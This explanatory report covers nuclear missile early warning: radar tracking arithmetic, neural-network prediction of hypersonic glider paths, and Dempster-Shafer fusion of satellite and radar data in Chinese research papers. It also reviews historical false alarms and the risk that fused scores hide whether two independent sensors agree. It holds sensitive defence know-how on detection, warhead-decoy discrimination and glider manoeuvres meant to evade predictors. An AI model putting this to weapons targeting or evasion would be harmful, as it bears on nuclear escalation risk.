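The radar sends out a pulse and calculates the target's distance from the time the echo takes to return, which is about 25 thousandths of a second for a target 3,700 km away. The direction of the beam gives the bearing and elevation. Each measurement is slightly wrong, and a single echo could come from a satellite, debris, a meteor trail or the aurora, so the computer links echoes from successive scans into a track.

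The radar's computer tracks a warhead with a filter, which alternates between predicting where the object will be and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. Suppose the filter estimates that a warhead is 3,000 km away and approaching at 6 km a second. Ten seconds later it should be 2,940 km away. The computer looks for an echo only in the prediction gate, the area around that point. If the prediction and the measurement each have a typical error of 1 km, their combined error is about 1.4 km. A gate that extends three times that far on each side would accept echoes within about 4 km of the predicted distance.

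Now suppose an echo arrives from 2,939 km. The most common filter, the Kalman filter, combines the two figures like this:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + M)

P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction, and M is the variance of the measurement. Here they are equal, so K is one half and the new estimate is 2,939.5 km. The filter also slightly raises its estimate of the closing speed, because the warhead was nearer than expected. As the track gets longer, P usually shrinks, so a single bad measurement has less effect.

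Above the atmosphere, almost nothing but gravity acts on a warhead, so its position and velocity at one moment (six numbers) determine the rest of its path. The computer predicts the impact point by calculating where that path meets the ground. This calculation is also a good test for false alarms, because a satellite's orbit never meets the ground.

Small tracking errors grow over the remaining flight. Suppose the radar takes one measurement a second and measures direction to within 0.05 degrees, or about 2.6 km to the side at a distance of 3,000 km. After a minute of tracking, the warhead's sideways speed would be uncertain by about 19 metres a second, which would put the predicted impact point off by about 11 km nine minutes later. After two minutes of tracking, the error would be under 4 km. An early estimate could be accurate enough to distinguish an attack on Beijing from one on a silo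 field, but not to identify which silo a warhead was heading for.

Machine learning can add little to predicting a warhead's path, because engineers already know the equations of motion. It is more likely to help tell warheads from decoys. That is difficult for a P-band radar, because its waves are about as long as a warhead is wide and so reveal little of the warhead's shape.

### Joining several scans

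A warhead's radar echo may be too weak to cross the detection threshold in any one scan. Combining several scans can help, as it does with infrared images. Liu, Chen and Yue's 2021 method, which Richter and Tom cite, combines scans inside the prediction gate.

A radar's computer can combine scans by adding up the echoes before deciding whether there is a target. Suppose a warhead's echo averages 3 standard deviations above the noise and the threshold is 4. One scan then has about a 16% chance of detecting it. If the computer adds three scans, the signal triples, but the noise grows only by the square root of three because its ups and downs partly cancel. The combined echo therefore averages 5.2 standard deviations above the noise, and the chance of detection rises to 88%. The chance that noise alone crosses the threshold stays at about 1 in 32,000 for each sum.

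The warhead moves between scans, so the computer has to work out which three echoes came from the same object. If the radar divides the sky into 10 million cells and an object could move to any of 1,000 cells between scans, the computer faces 10 trillion possible combinations, and noise would produce some 300 million false matches. If the prediction gate narrows these to 300 plausible paths, noise produces a false match about once in 100 attempts.

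The gate works only once there is a track to predict from, so it does little to help detect a new object for the first time. It can also cause a missed attack if a target turns sharply and leaves the gate, because the computer then adds up noise from the wrong place.

Very fast targets create another kind of false alarm. South China Morning Post's *China's new interception radar can track 10 hypersonic missiles* reports that phantom images often outnumber the real targets on a radar screen. A Chinese team built a radar that compares results from three frequency bands transmitted at once, and reported that this removed the phantoms entirely. The team tested it in a laboratory with instruments that imitated moving targets, which are much easier to pick out than real missiles in a crowded sky.

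### Gliders and learned prediction

A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high speed, then glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn as it does so. Both assumptions behind the calculation above fail for it because it flies low and forces other than gravity act on it. The following table applies the horizon formula to four kinds of weapon, each heading straight for a radar at sea level, using round, illustrative heights and speeds.

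| Weapon | Height | Distance when it clears the horizon | Speed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead | 1,000 km | 3,700 km | 6.2 km/s | 10 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 50 km | 800 km | 3 km/s | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Bomber | 12 km | 390 km | 0.25 km/s | 26 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 50 m | 25 km | 0.25 km/s | under 2 minutes |

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2026), a US Air Force research centre, writes that gliders cross from one radar's field of view to the next so fast that continuous tracking seems impossible. This probably overstates the problem, because a capable radar can track a glider while it is in view. But the glider may be in view for only a few minutes, and the next radar then has to find it again. The institute suggests that this is why American missile-defence developers increasingly want satellites in lower orbits, which can track the glider from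 above and hand over tracking from one satellite to another.

A ballistic prediction would also put a glider's impact in the wrong place. Without lift, a glider 50 km up and moving at 4 km a second would hit the ground in about two minutes, less than 500 km ahead. With lift, it may travel much farther and turn to either side. To predict its path, a computer has to estimate how the glider is steering as well as where it is.

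Zhang Junbiao and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy published a method for predicting a glider's path with deep learning. Chen reported in June 2022, in *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course*, that an air defence system using the method could start its response with three minutes' lead.

A glider's mass, shape and control system affect how it flies, but the defender usually doesn't know them. The network therefore learns from the early part of the observed flight and calculates the glider's most probable course for the last part. It first removes noise from the tracking data, then gives most weight to the latest and most important measurements. According to the South China Morning Post story, the network runs on a laptop and gives a result within 15 seconds. In simulated tests it worked against weapons flying at up to Mach 12, or 12 times the speed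 of sound.

The story also gives an average "target zone" of 8 km, which seems to mean the typical error. If that is the error at three minutes, it is impressive, but it is possible only if the glider moves much as the network predicts. At 4 km a second, a glider travels 720 km in three minutes, and a steady turn at half the acceleration of gravity would carry it nearly 80 km to one side in that time. Earlier data cannot show a turn that the glider has not begun, so the network could predict the turn only if it had also predicted the target. A Beijing radar researcher said in the same story that the hot, electrically charged gas around the glider can distort both radar and heat signals, so the network's input may also be poor.

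In a companion paper, *Research on Maneuvering State Recognition Method of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2022) tried to recognise what a glider is doing at each moment, which could help predict its path. They divided its movements into eight classes and simulated flights with different starting conditions and controls. They then converted radar tracks into features that describe the motion and trained a network to identify the class of movement from those features.

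The network combines convolution, which picks out patterns among neighbouring values; long short-term memory (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries forward useful information; and attention, which gives some steps more weight than others. It labelled 97.75% of its validation data correctly, against 82.31% for an ordinary LSTM. In a further simulation with 43,200 points, it labelled 92.36% correctly, against 71.53% for the ordinary LSTM. Removing attention lowered the network's accuracy in this simulation only slightly, to about 91.7%.

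Even the best network's accuracy thus fell by more than five percentage points between two sets of simulated data. It would probably fall further with real gliders, which may not fit the eight classes. Accuracy also depended on how much of the flight the network could use. On the validation data, it was highest with 250 time steps and fell to 91.25% with 50. If a radar supplied one measurement a second, 250 steps would take over four minutes, about as long as a glider stays in view of one radar. A faster update rate would ease this problem.

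Zhang was a doctoral student at the time, and a military fund for postgraduates paid for the work. The paper is therefore good evidence of what the academy teaches and supervises, but we can infer little from it about what the Aerospace Force uses.

Later work keeps the same basic approach. *Intelligent trajectory recognition and prediction method for hypersonic glider vehicle* (2024) uses an LSTM network to recognise whether a glider is gliding steadily, skipping, weaving or turning, then predicts its path with a model fitted to that manoeuvre. Its results again come from simulation. *Space-based deep learning multi-model tracking of hypersonic targets* (2026) addresses the problem that a single filter cannot stably track a glider making S-shaped or C-shaped turns. It proposes using several motion models together with deep learning, and tracks from space to avoid the short horizon of a ground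 radar.

Chinese engineers are also working on making gliders harder to predict. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* describes research at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics on neural networks for manoeuvring. Most of a glider's manoeuvres today are programmed before flight. If a glider could instead choose its turns in response to the defence, a predictor trained on a fixed library of manoeuvres would have to predict movements outside that library.

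### Cruise missiles, stealth aircraft and what the warning is for

Cruise missiles and bombers are slower but present other problems. A cruise missile can change direction at any point, so its target is hard to predict from its current course. It can also fly close to the ground, where the earth's curve hides it from distant radar. Putting the radar on high ground helps only a little. From Yiyuan's height of about 700 metres, the line of sight to a missile flying at 50 metres extends to roughly 120 km.

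A stealth aircraft reflects very little of a radar's beam back to it. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so making the reflection 10,000 times weaker cuts the detection range to a tenth. Stealth shaping is less effective against long-wavelength radar, such as P-band radar. In 2016, Hu Cheng and colleagues studied another approach, which places the transmitter and receiver apart to detect the disturbance an aircraft causes as it passes between them.

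To launch a nuclear counterattack on warning of these weapons, China would need great confidence in sensors that have trouble even finding them. Richter and Tom think the People's Liberation Army wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down. They cite Zheng Jiancheng and colleagues, who compared the warning characteristics of ordinary and hypersonic cruise missiles in 2022 and presented better detection as part of missile defence. Hu's paper and a 2015 paper on radar against stealth aircraft also treat the subject as air defence.

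The work on gliders fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues name interception as a use of path prediction, and so does a Chinese review, *Trajectory Prediction Technology for High-speed High-maneuvering Targets*. Interception also requires more accurate prediction than retaliation does. An interceptor has to meet the glider at a particular point, so an error of a few kilometres matters. A leader deciding whether to retaliate mainly needs to know that an attack is under way, and an infrared satellite may already have detected the rocket that launched the glider.

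Still, this evidence comes from a handful of papers, and papers in a journal called *Modern Defense Technology* could be expected to be about defence. Zhang's work and the review also list threat assessment as a use, and such an assessment could inform a nuclear decision as well as an interception. Richter and Tom report that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* includes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft under strategic early warning. The textbook also stresses the value of reacting quickly in a counterattack.

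They also cite a Chinese expert who argued in the *Global Times* in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. Better tracking would not show which type of warhead the missile carries.

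## Machine learning that combines infrared and radar data

Before a computer can fuse a satellite's record of a launch with a later radar track, it must establish that both belong to the same missile. Most of the Chinese papers on this subject address the narrower problem of telling a warhead from the decoys and debris flying with it, so that an interceptor can hit the right object. The same methods could help sort real attacks from false alarms, but most of the papers do not test them for that purpose.

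### Three levels of fusion

Engineers can combine data at three levels, depending on how much processing each sensor's own software does first.

| Level | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | Pixel values or radar echoes | One combined signal, which software then searches for targets |
| Features | Measured properties, such as temperature, speed or strength of the radar reflection | One classification and score, based on all the features together |
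| Decisions | Each sensor's own classification and its confidence | One classification with a combined confidence |

Combining raw signals preserves weak evidence that each sensor alone would discard, as adding up several radar scans does. If a missile's signal averages 3 standard deviations above the noise in each of two sensors and the detection threshold is 4, the chance that at least one sensor detects it is 29%. Adding the two signals before applying the threshold raises the chance to about 60%. Adding signals works well for two radars or two infrared cameras, but it is much harder with one of each because an infrared pixel and a radar echo measure different things in different units.

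Features from different sensors are easier to combine because the software can put them in one list. In *基于优化概率神经网络和红外多光谱融合的大气层外空间弹道目标识别* (a paper on recognising ballistic targets above the atmosphere), Zhang, Yang and Wang (2014) compared an object's brightness in several infrared bands to find its temperature, then used temperature and brightness to calculate the area radiating heat. A thin decoy changes temperature faster than a heavy warhead, so they used the rate of temperature change and the radiating area as features. Their neural network then sorted simulated objects into four classes.

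*Recognition of Ballistic Targets by Fusing Micro-Motion Features with Networks* does something similar with radar. A warhead's spin and wobble leave patterns in its distance from the radar and in the frequency of its echo. The method extracts features from both and is trained to bring the features of objects in the same class closer together. Its tests were also simulations.

Decision-level fusion requires each sensor to send only a few values, such as "missile, 0.7". This suits sensors as different as a satellite and a radar, and it keeps their results separate so that people can check one against the other. However, it discards all the weaker evidence behind each result.

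### Matching a launch to a warhead

A Chinese warning satellite and a Chinese radar would rarely observe an American intercontinental missile at the same time. A radar in Heilongjiang would first detect a warhead from Montana about twelve minutes after the missile's engines stop. During those twelve minutes, the computer has to predict the warhead's path from the satellite data. If the satellite estimate of its velocity when the engines stop is wrong by 50 metres a second, the predicted position will be wrong by roughly 36 km when the radar first detects the warhead.

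The computer also has to convert all the data to the same time and coordinate systems. A timing error of a tenth of a second misplaces a warhead moving at 6 km a second by 600 metres. A single satellite measures only a direction, and from 36,000 km up, an error of 0.01 degrees shifts the apparent position of a launch by more than 6 km. Taking more measurements reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a constant error, such as a sensor always pointing slightly to the left. Engineers correct constant errors by observing objects whose positions they already know, such as stars for an infrared telescope or catalogued satellites for a radar.

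The computer then measures how far each radar track is from the predicted position and compares that distance with the typical error. If the typical error is 36 km, a track 40 km away is a plausible match, whereas one 200 km away probably belongs to something else. Matching is fairly easy with one missile, but ten launches and ten tracks can be paired in 3.6 million ways, and missiles fired from the same silo field at the same region may all be plausible matches for one another's tracks. Some missiles also release several warheads, so one launch can correspond to many tracks. In a large attack, matching groups may be more realistic than matching individual missiles.

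Yu, Liu and Wang (2012), in *基于滑窗 MCMC 的弹道导弹分导团目标数据关联研究*, studied a related problem, in which an unknown number of warheads from one missile re-enter close together at nearly the same speed. Their program looks for the most probable way to assign measurements to warheads by sampling possible assignments rather than listing them all, and it considers only a recent window of time. In simulations it matched crowded targets more reliably than a standard method and needed far less computation.

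If the radar is close enough to detect the missile while its engines are still burning, the two sensors can track it together. The radar supplies distance and direction, while the infrared sensors in space supply only direction. *Sensor fusion for boost phase interception of ballistic missiles*, a thesis in the archive of the US Naval Postgraduate School, models this case and compares four ways to combine the results: a plain average, a weighted average, a Kalman filter and a Bayesian method. A weighted average gives the more accurate sensor more influence. If the infrared direction has a typical error of one unit and the radar's has three, the usual weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Such methods could help China track a missile launched near its coast, but Chinese radars cannot detect a missile rising from Montana.

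### Dempster's rule

Once the computer has matched the sensors' reports, it can combine their decisions. Several Chinese papers use Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows part of the belief for each sensor to be assigned to "unknown". Belief assigned to "other" counts as evidence that the object is something harmless, so if a radar has not yet detected the object, all the belief for that radar should go to "unknown".

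Suppose the infrared sensor gives 0.7 to "missile" and 0.3 to "unknown", and the radar gives 0.6 to "missile", 0.2 to "other" and 0.2 to "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies each infrared value by each radar value:

| | Radar: missile (0.6) | Radar: other (0.2) | Radar: unknown (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared: missile (0.7) | 0.42, missile | 0.14, conflict | 0.14, missile |
| Infrared: unknown (0.3) | 0.18, missile | 0.06, other | 0.06, unknown |

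"Missile" combined with "unknown" counts as "missile", because "unknown" does not contradict anything. "Missile" combined with "other" is impossible, so the rule discards that 0.14 and divides the rest by what remains:

belief in "missile" = (0.42 + 0.14 + 0.18) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.74 / 0.86 = 0.86

(The divisor and the answer are both about 0.86 by coincidence.) "Other" and "unknown" each get 0.07. The combined belief in a missile is higher than the belief from either sensor alone, which averaging could not produce.

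The rule works well when a sensor provides no information. If the radar assigns all its belief to "unknown", the combined belief in a missile stays at the infrared sensor's 0.7. But if the radar should be able to detect a missile and finds nothing, its software should assign most of its belief to "other". With 0.8 on "other" and 0.2 on "unknown", the combined belief in a missile falls to 0.32. A fusion system therefore needs data on each radar's coverage, because finding nothing is evidence against a missile only if the radar should have been able to detect it.

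The rule depends on two assumptions that matter a great deal for early warning: that both reports concern the same object, and that the sensors' errors are independent. If the satellite has detected glare and the radar has detected debris, wrongly matching the reports can turn two weak errors into a belief of 0.86. Entering the same infrared report twice raises the belief from 0.7 to 0.91 without adding any information.

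The score of 0.86 is also not the probability that China is under attack, because the calculation doesn't include how rare attacks are. If harmless events produce such a score even once a year, nearly all alarms at that level will be false.

### When the sensors conflict

Dempster's rule can give absurd answers when reports conflict strongly. Li Changxi, a researcher at the Air Force Early Warning Academy who was not involved in Li Wenjie's papers on false alarms, has worked on this problem. In *A new method of ballistic mission target recognition* ("mission" is a slip for "missile"), Li, Zhou and Lin (2015) point out that enemy disguise or jamming can easily cause such conflicts. Their example has five sensors: an air surveillance radar, an airborne radar, a device that identifies friendly aircraft, a receiver that picks up enemy transmissions and an optical sensor. For each sensor, they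 divide belief among "warhead", "decoy" and "other".

In one case, four sensors give 0.5 or more to "warhead", but the fifth gives it zero and gives 0.9 to "decoy". Because the rule multiplies the sensors' values, that one zero makes the combined belief in "warhead" zero. "Other" gets 0.75, although no sensor gave it more than 0.35. In another case, all five sensors give "other" 0.1, but each alternative gets zero from at least one sensor, so the combined belief in "other" is 1.

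Li and his co-authors suggest separating the conflicting reports from the rest. Their method uses Dempster's rule to combine the reports that agree. It replaces the conflicting reports with a new estimate from a database of expert knowledge, which includes target characteristics and the position and performance of each sensor. It then combines the two results.

| Case | Belief in "warhead" by Dempster's rule | By the method of Li and colleagues |
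|---|---|---|
| Little conflict | 0.98 | 0.98 (the same rule) |
| One sensor certain of a warhead, one certain of a decoy | No result | 0.95 |
| One sensor gives "warhead" zero | 0 | 0.97 |
| Every alternative except "other" gets a zero | 0 | 0.96 |

These results are less impressive than they look. The sensor values and the experts' estimates are all invented, and the estimates always favour "warhead", with three of the four giving it 0.75 and the other 0.6. The paper also treats the object as a real warhead throughout and rates the method that gives "warhead" the highest score as best, which tests only for missed attacks. A system that called everything a warhead would do even better, so the examples cannot show how often the method would mistake a decoy for a warhead.

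A simpler remedy is to assign some of a sensor's belief to "unknown". None of the five sensors does this, so each is in effect treated as perfectly reliable. If the designers trusted the conflicting sensor only 90% and moved the remaining 10% of its belief to "unknown", Dempster's rule would give "warhead" about 0.75 instead of zero, without any expert database. The authors acknowledge that they have not solved how to set the experts' trust, or shown that the system is robust and fast enough.

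*Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* handles conflicting results more gradually. It weights each technique by its estimated reliability and by how well its result agrees with the others. In simulation, this suppressed outlying results. In nuclear warning, though, the outlier may be correct. For example, if glare causes false detections in other sensors, a radar that detects nothing may be the only accurate one.

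### The MIMO-FNN papers

Li's group later replaced much of this hand-built reasoning with a neural network. *Temporal-Spatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (Li, Zhou et al., 2017) describes a "MIMO-FNN" model. MIMO stands for "multiple input, multiple output" and FNN for "fuzzy neural network" (模糊神经网络), though FNN often means "feedforward neural network" elsewhere. The authors' affiliations include the academy, PLA Unit 66132 in Beijing and a computer science department at a college in Fujian.

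"Fuzzy" refers to a kind of logic in which a statement can be partly true. An object might count as "cooling slowly" to a degree of 0.8 and as "wobbling steadily" to a degree of 0.6. A rule could classify an object that cools slowly and wobbles steadily as a warhead. If the network takes the smaller of the two degrees, this rule supports "warhead" at 0.6. In a typical fuzzy neural network, one layer converts measurements into such degrees, another applies the rules, and a final layer adds up the results into a score for each type of object. Training adjusts where "slowly" begins and ends, and how much each rule counts. An engineer can read the rules afterwards, which is much harder with an ordinary deep network.

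The 2017 model feeds several features from several sensors into a network based on fusion in several layers. This is the "spatial" part of the title. For the "temporal" part, the software fuses the result for the present moment with the result for the next one, then compares the outcome with a recognition threshold. It adds observations one at a time until the outcome reaches the threshold, then issues a decision.

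Stopping at a threshold saves time on easy targets. For example, suppose the software combines observations by Dempster's rule and stops when its belief that an object is a warhead reaches 0.95. If each look gives 0.8 to "warhead" and 0.2 to "unknown", two looks are enough. If each look gives only 0.5 to "warhead" and the rest to "unknown", the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, so the software needs five looks.

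The same arithmetic can produce a high belief in a missile that isn't there. Five looks at a lasting glint also reach 0.97 if each assigns 0.5 to "missile", because the rule counts each repetition as independent evidence. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* does use Dempster-Shafer theory to update its results over time. A designer could reduce the problem by giving less weight to observations that are close together in time or by requiring new kinds of evidence, such as acceleration, before the belief can rise further.

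The paper's abstract says that an experiment confirmed the model's effectiveness and good resistance to noise. It gives no accuracy figures and does not name the features, so it is weak evidence of how large the improvement was. The basic idea was not new, as the paper cites Chinese work from as early as 2004 on combining data across sensors and time, and a 2008 paper that already used a neural network to do this. *Investigation on Intelligent Attribute Information Fusion* likewise combines a fuzzy neural network with Dempster-Shafer reasoning, using simulated data from an infrared sensor, a radar and a device for identifying friendly aircraft.

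Lin Han, Li Changxi and Chen Lijuan followed up in 2018 with "Ballistic Missile Target Recognition Method Based on MIMO-FNN Model" in *Modern Defense Technology*. According to Richter and Tom, it too fuses a missile's characteristics from several sensors into a single output. The title no longer mentions time, which suggests that the paper concentrates on the network rather than on adding successive observations. Li and Lin co-wrote all three papers from 2015 to 2018, so the papers are one small group's line of work.

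### From fuzzy rules to deep learning

Newer Chinese papers more often use deep networks to learn features from the data. In *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM*, Yang, Wei and Zhang (2024) tried to distinguish warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris. They turned radar echoes into images showing how the frequency changes over time, then used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, to extract features from the images. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that works well with few examples, then assigned the class. Adding this classifier improved recognition by only 1.9% on average over ResNet18 alone. The combination beat three other networks by 4% to 16% in average precision across different noise levels. All the radar data came from simulated flights and reflections.

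In *基于DTCWT-VAE的弹道中段目标RCS识别*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) processed a record of how strongly an object reflects radar, then trained a network to summarise it in a few hidden variables. In *Ballistic target recognition method based on multi-dimensional features*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), from the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, combined several radar features, including ones that show how the object moves. They argue that statistics of reflection strength alone have become less effective against modern countermeasures.

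These three papers are about radar alone. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022) does use fusion, but it combines the decisions of several radars. The system estimates how reliable each radar's features are during operation and sets the weights accordingly. This is better than fixed weights because a radar that sees a warhead end-on may be nearly useless for a minute and then become the best sensor available. But because all the radars rely on reflected radio waves, a decoy that reflects them exactly like a warhead could fool every radar, whereas an infrared sensor might detect that the decoy cools too fast.

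One of the most recent papers, *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2026), identifies missiles by their motion rather than their appearance. It uses residuals, the differences between an observed track and the track that a flight model predicts. The model includes the Earth's flattening and a coefficient for air resistance. This approach is attractive because an enemy can disguise a warhead's shape or temperature much more easily than its response to gravity. However, a decoy in space follows the same path as a warhead, so residuals are better for separating missiles from other objects than for finding the warhead among decoys.

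Recent progress in this group of papers has therefore been mainly in classifying data from one kind of sensor. Better classifiers would still help a fusion system by giving it better evidence to combine. But the papers do not show that anyone has solved the problem of linking a satellite's record of a launch to a radar track that begins twelve minutes later.

### A design from Korla

The paper by Xue Guibin and colleagues, from the units linked to the Korla missile test complex, covers a whole recognition system. Richter and Tom report that the system is meant to make missile detection faster and more automated by fusing data from several sensors. They date the paper to 2022 in their text, but their endnote places it in issue 12 of the 2021 volume of *Digital Technology and Applications*. The 2021 date is more likely because it comes with a volume and page numbers, and the 2022 date may reflect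 when the paper appeared online.

The paper is only three pages long, which leaves little room for test results. But the researchers may have access to real missile flights and working sensors. If so, they would know the practical problems of connecting them.

Saalman's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems in which AI supports decision-making and situational awareness. This comes closer to a claim about deployment, but the description would also fit an AI program that helps one radar sort its echoes, so it does not establish that China uses machine learning to fuse satellite and radar data. The survey also relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports because China has released little official information.

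### Which gains the tests support

Richter and Tom name three advantages of fusion, though the evidence for them is uneven: it reduces the effect of noise or errors in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection and response.

Resistance to noise is the best-supported benefit. Li and colleagues report it for the 2017 model, and *Investigation on Intelligent Attribute Information Fusion* reports strong resistance to interference. But simulations can easily exaggerate this benefit. Suppose an infrared sensor and a radar each mistake a decoy for a warhead 10% of the time. If the simulator generates their errors independently, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If an enemy has designed the decoy to deceive both sensors, both may be wrong nearly 10% of the time, and fusion will hardly help.

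Realistic data for both sensors are also hard to produce. Liu, Chen and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology explain in *Research on infrared irradiance data stimulation for ballistic targets recognition* (2016) that earlier infrared simulators mainly produced images for detection and tracking. To train a recognition system, a simulator has to show how a target's brightness changes across its full range of possible movements. For fusion, a second simulator has to produce radar echoes from the same object making the same movements, or the network may learn combinations of infrared and radar signals that never occur in reality.

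There is less evidence on sensor failure. The papers on conflicting reports show that a system can recover from one wrong sensor, at least with invented or simulated values, but not what happens when a sensor stops reporting. Dempster's rule is designed to handle missing reports, as the radar example shows, but a neural network trained on both sensors may give unpredictable results if half its inputs disappear. Developers can prepare the network for this by removing one sensor's data from some of the training examples. They would then need to test it with each sensor missing, because a network that works well without radar might still fail without infrared.

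*Investigation on Intelligent Attribute Information Fusion* reports that its method greatly speeds up calculation. Li and colleagues set out in 2017 to fix the low efficiency of older methods, but the experimental results they highlight are effectiveness and resistance to noise. Faster calculation does not necessarily mean earlier warning, because fusion cannot start until there is a radar track.

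Sharing data could save some time when the warhead appears. With a typical prediction error of 36 km, a radar 3,700 km away could use the satellite data to concentrate on a patch of sky about three degrees wide, instead of the 120 degrees it might otherwise have to search. It could then look at that patch more often and start a track sooner. This would require only a good prediction and a fast data link, without any machine learning.

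## Whether combined data weaken confirmation by two independent sensors

When a computer merges satellite and radar data into one score, the person reading it may not know whether both sensors detected an attack or only one. The main American safeguard against false alarms depends on that person knowing this.

### Why the second sensor uses different physics

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that two-sensor confirmation, or dual phenomenology, backs up the satellites' heat signal with a radar track of the object. Radar gets no echo from sunlight reflected off a cloud, which can look like a missile plume in the infrared. Debris in orbit does return an echo, but it has no burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect. In October 1979 an American radar mistook an old rocket body, about to fall out of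 orbit, for a submarine-launched missile. A second radar might have made the same mistake, but an infrared satellite would have seen no launch.

Hart and Goldwater call the second sensor a cross-check for ambiguous data, which is looser than a ban on launching without it. The 2011 American instruction that Hayes analyses also rates infrared and radar coverage separately. Coverage is "green" if it includes at least 75% of a threat area and "red" if it includes less than 25%, so commanders can know in advance where a second sensor could not confirm an attack.

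The rule has drawbacks. Waiting for a radar in Heilongjiang to detect a warhead from Montana would take up half the missile's flight time. Hart and Goldwater also point out that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many ground sensors early in an attack. A country that follows the rule has to decide beforehand whether a radar that suddenly stops working counts as missing confirmation or as evidence of an attack. According to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, sensors that detect nuclear explosions can provide the second source. But they can confirm an attack only after a warhead has exploded, which is too late for a country that wants to launch before the first impact.

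### The false alarms of 1980 and 1983

On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty chip at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assessed the warning data, had caused the false warning. NORAD constantly checked its communication lines by sending other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s.

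No sensor had failed. The other command posts also received data directly from the satellites and from radars that detect submarine-launched missiles, and those displays showed no missiles. The false numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from post to post. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, according to a reconstruction from declassified documents by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023). An officer at the Pentagon called in more senior commanders 24 minutes after the first false reading, although every post already believed the data were wrong. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

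The error arose after NORAD had processed the sensor data, so a second kind of sensor did not help anyone who saw only NORAD's message. The direct feeds revealed the error. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare the direct data with NORAD's.

Random numbers are fairly easy to distrust, but false warnings can also look realistic. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a realistic training simulation of a massive Soviet attack into NORAD's computer. Officers cancelled the alert after checking the raw satellite data and the radars, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A badly trained model could produce a similarly plausible false attack, and officers would again need the underlying data to recognize it as false.

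In the Soviet sun-glare alarm of 26 September 1983, the sensor was wrong. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle to reduce glare. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that near the equinox this angle lined up the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana, so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The computer reported five launches. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before.

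Only the satellites had raised the alarm. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked for visual confirmation of the launches and reported a false alarm. Petrov also reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. That reasoning was right, but it relied on the number of missiles reported, which depended on how many clouds happened to reflect the sun.

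Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the glare had produced hundreds of false reports. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disagrees, arguing that at least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre and that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before firing. If so, waiting for explosions was a stronger safeguard than any check on the sensors, and a country that planned to launch before impact would not have that safeguard.

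The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a geostationary satellite to watch the same missile fields from a second angle. Two sensors like these can be independent for one cause of error, such as glare, but not for another, because both use infrared.

Chinese military readers could have learned about both cases from a 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. According to Richter and Tom, the article used them to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Even if a human makes the launch decision, planners must still decide what evidence that person should see.

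### The argument that China lacks the rule

Richter and Tom accept that China has built both kinds of sensor and could follow a two-sensor rule. They doubt that it does, partly because Chinese military writing stresses speed so heavily. A 2015 white paper gave priority to early warning and rapid response. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for keeping land-based missiles on high alert and hardly mentions false alarms. More recently, a research director in the Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command and control. Planners with these priorities may be reluctant to lose time waiting for radar.

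They also argue that fusion can make the rule hard to apply. A command centre has to know which sensor each detection came from, and a single merged verdict can hide this. In the few minutes available, officers might accept a confident verdict without asking whether two separate systems agree. Dempster's rule, the method for combining beliefs used in several of the Chinese papers, shows how this could happen:

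| What the sensors report | Satellite's belief in "missile" | Radar's belief | Combined belief in "missile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detect something | 0.7 | 0.6 "missile", 0.2 "other" | 0.86 |
| The radar cannot see that far yet | 0.9 | all "unknown" | 0.90 |
| The radar should see a missile but finds nothing | 0.99 | 0.8 "other", 0.2 "unknown" | 0.95 |

The values are invented, and any belief not listed is "unknown". Only the top row would count as confirmed under a two-sensor rule, yet it has the lowest combined score. In the bottom row, an overconfident satellite classifier outweighs the radar's finding that nothing is there.

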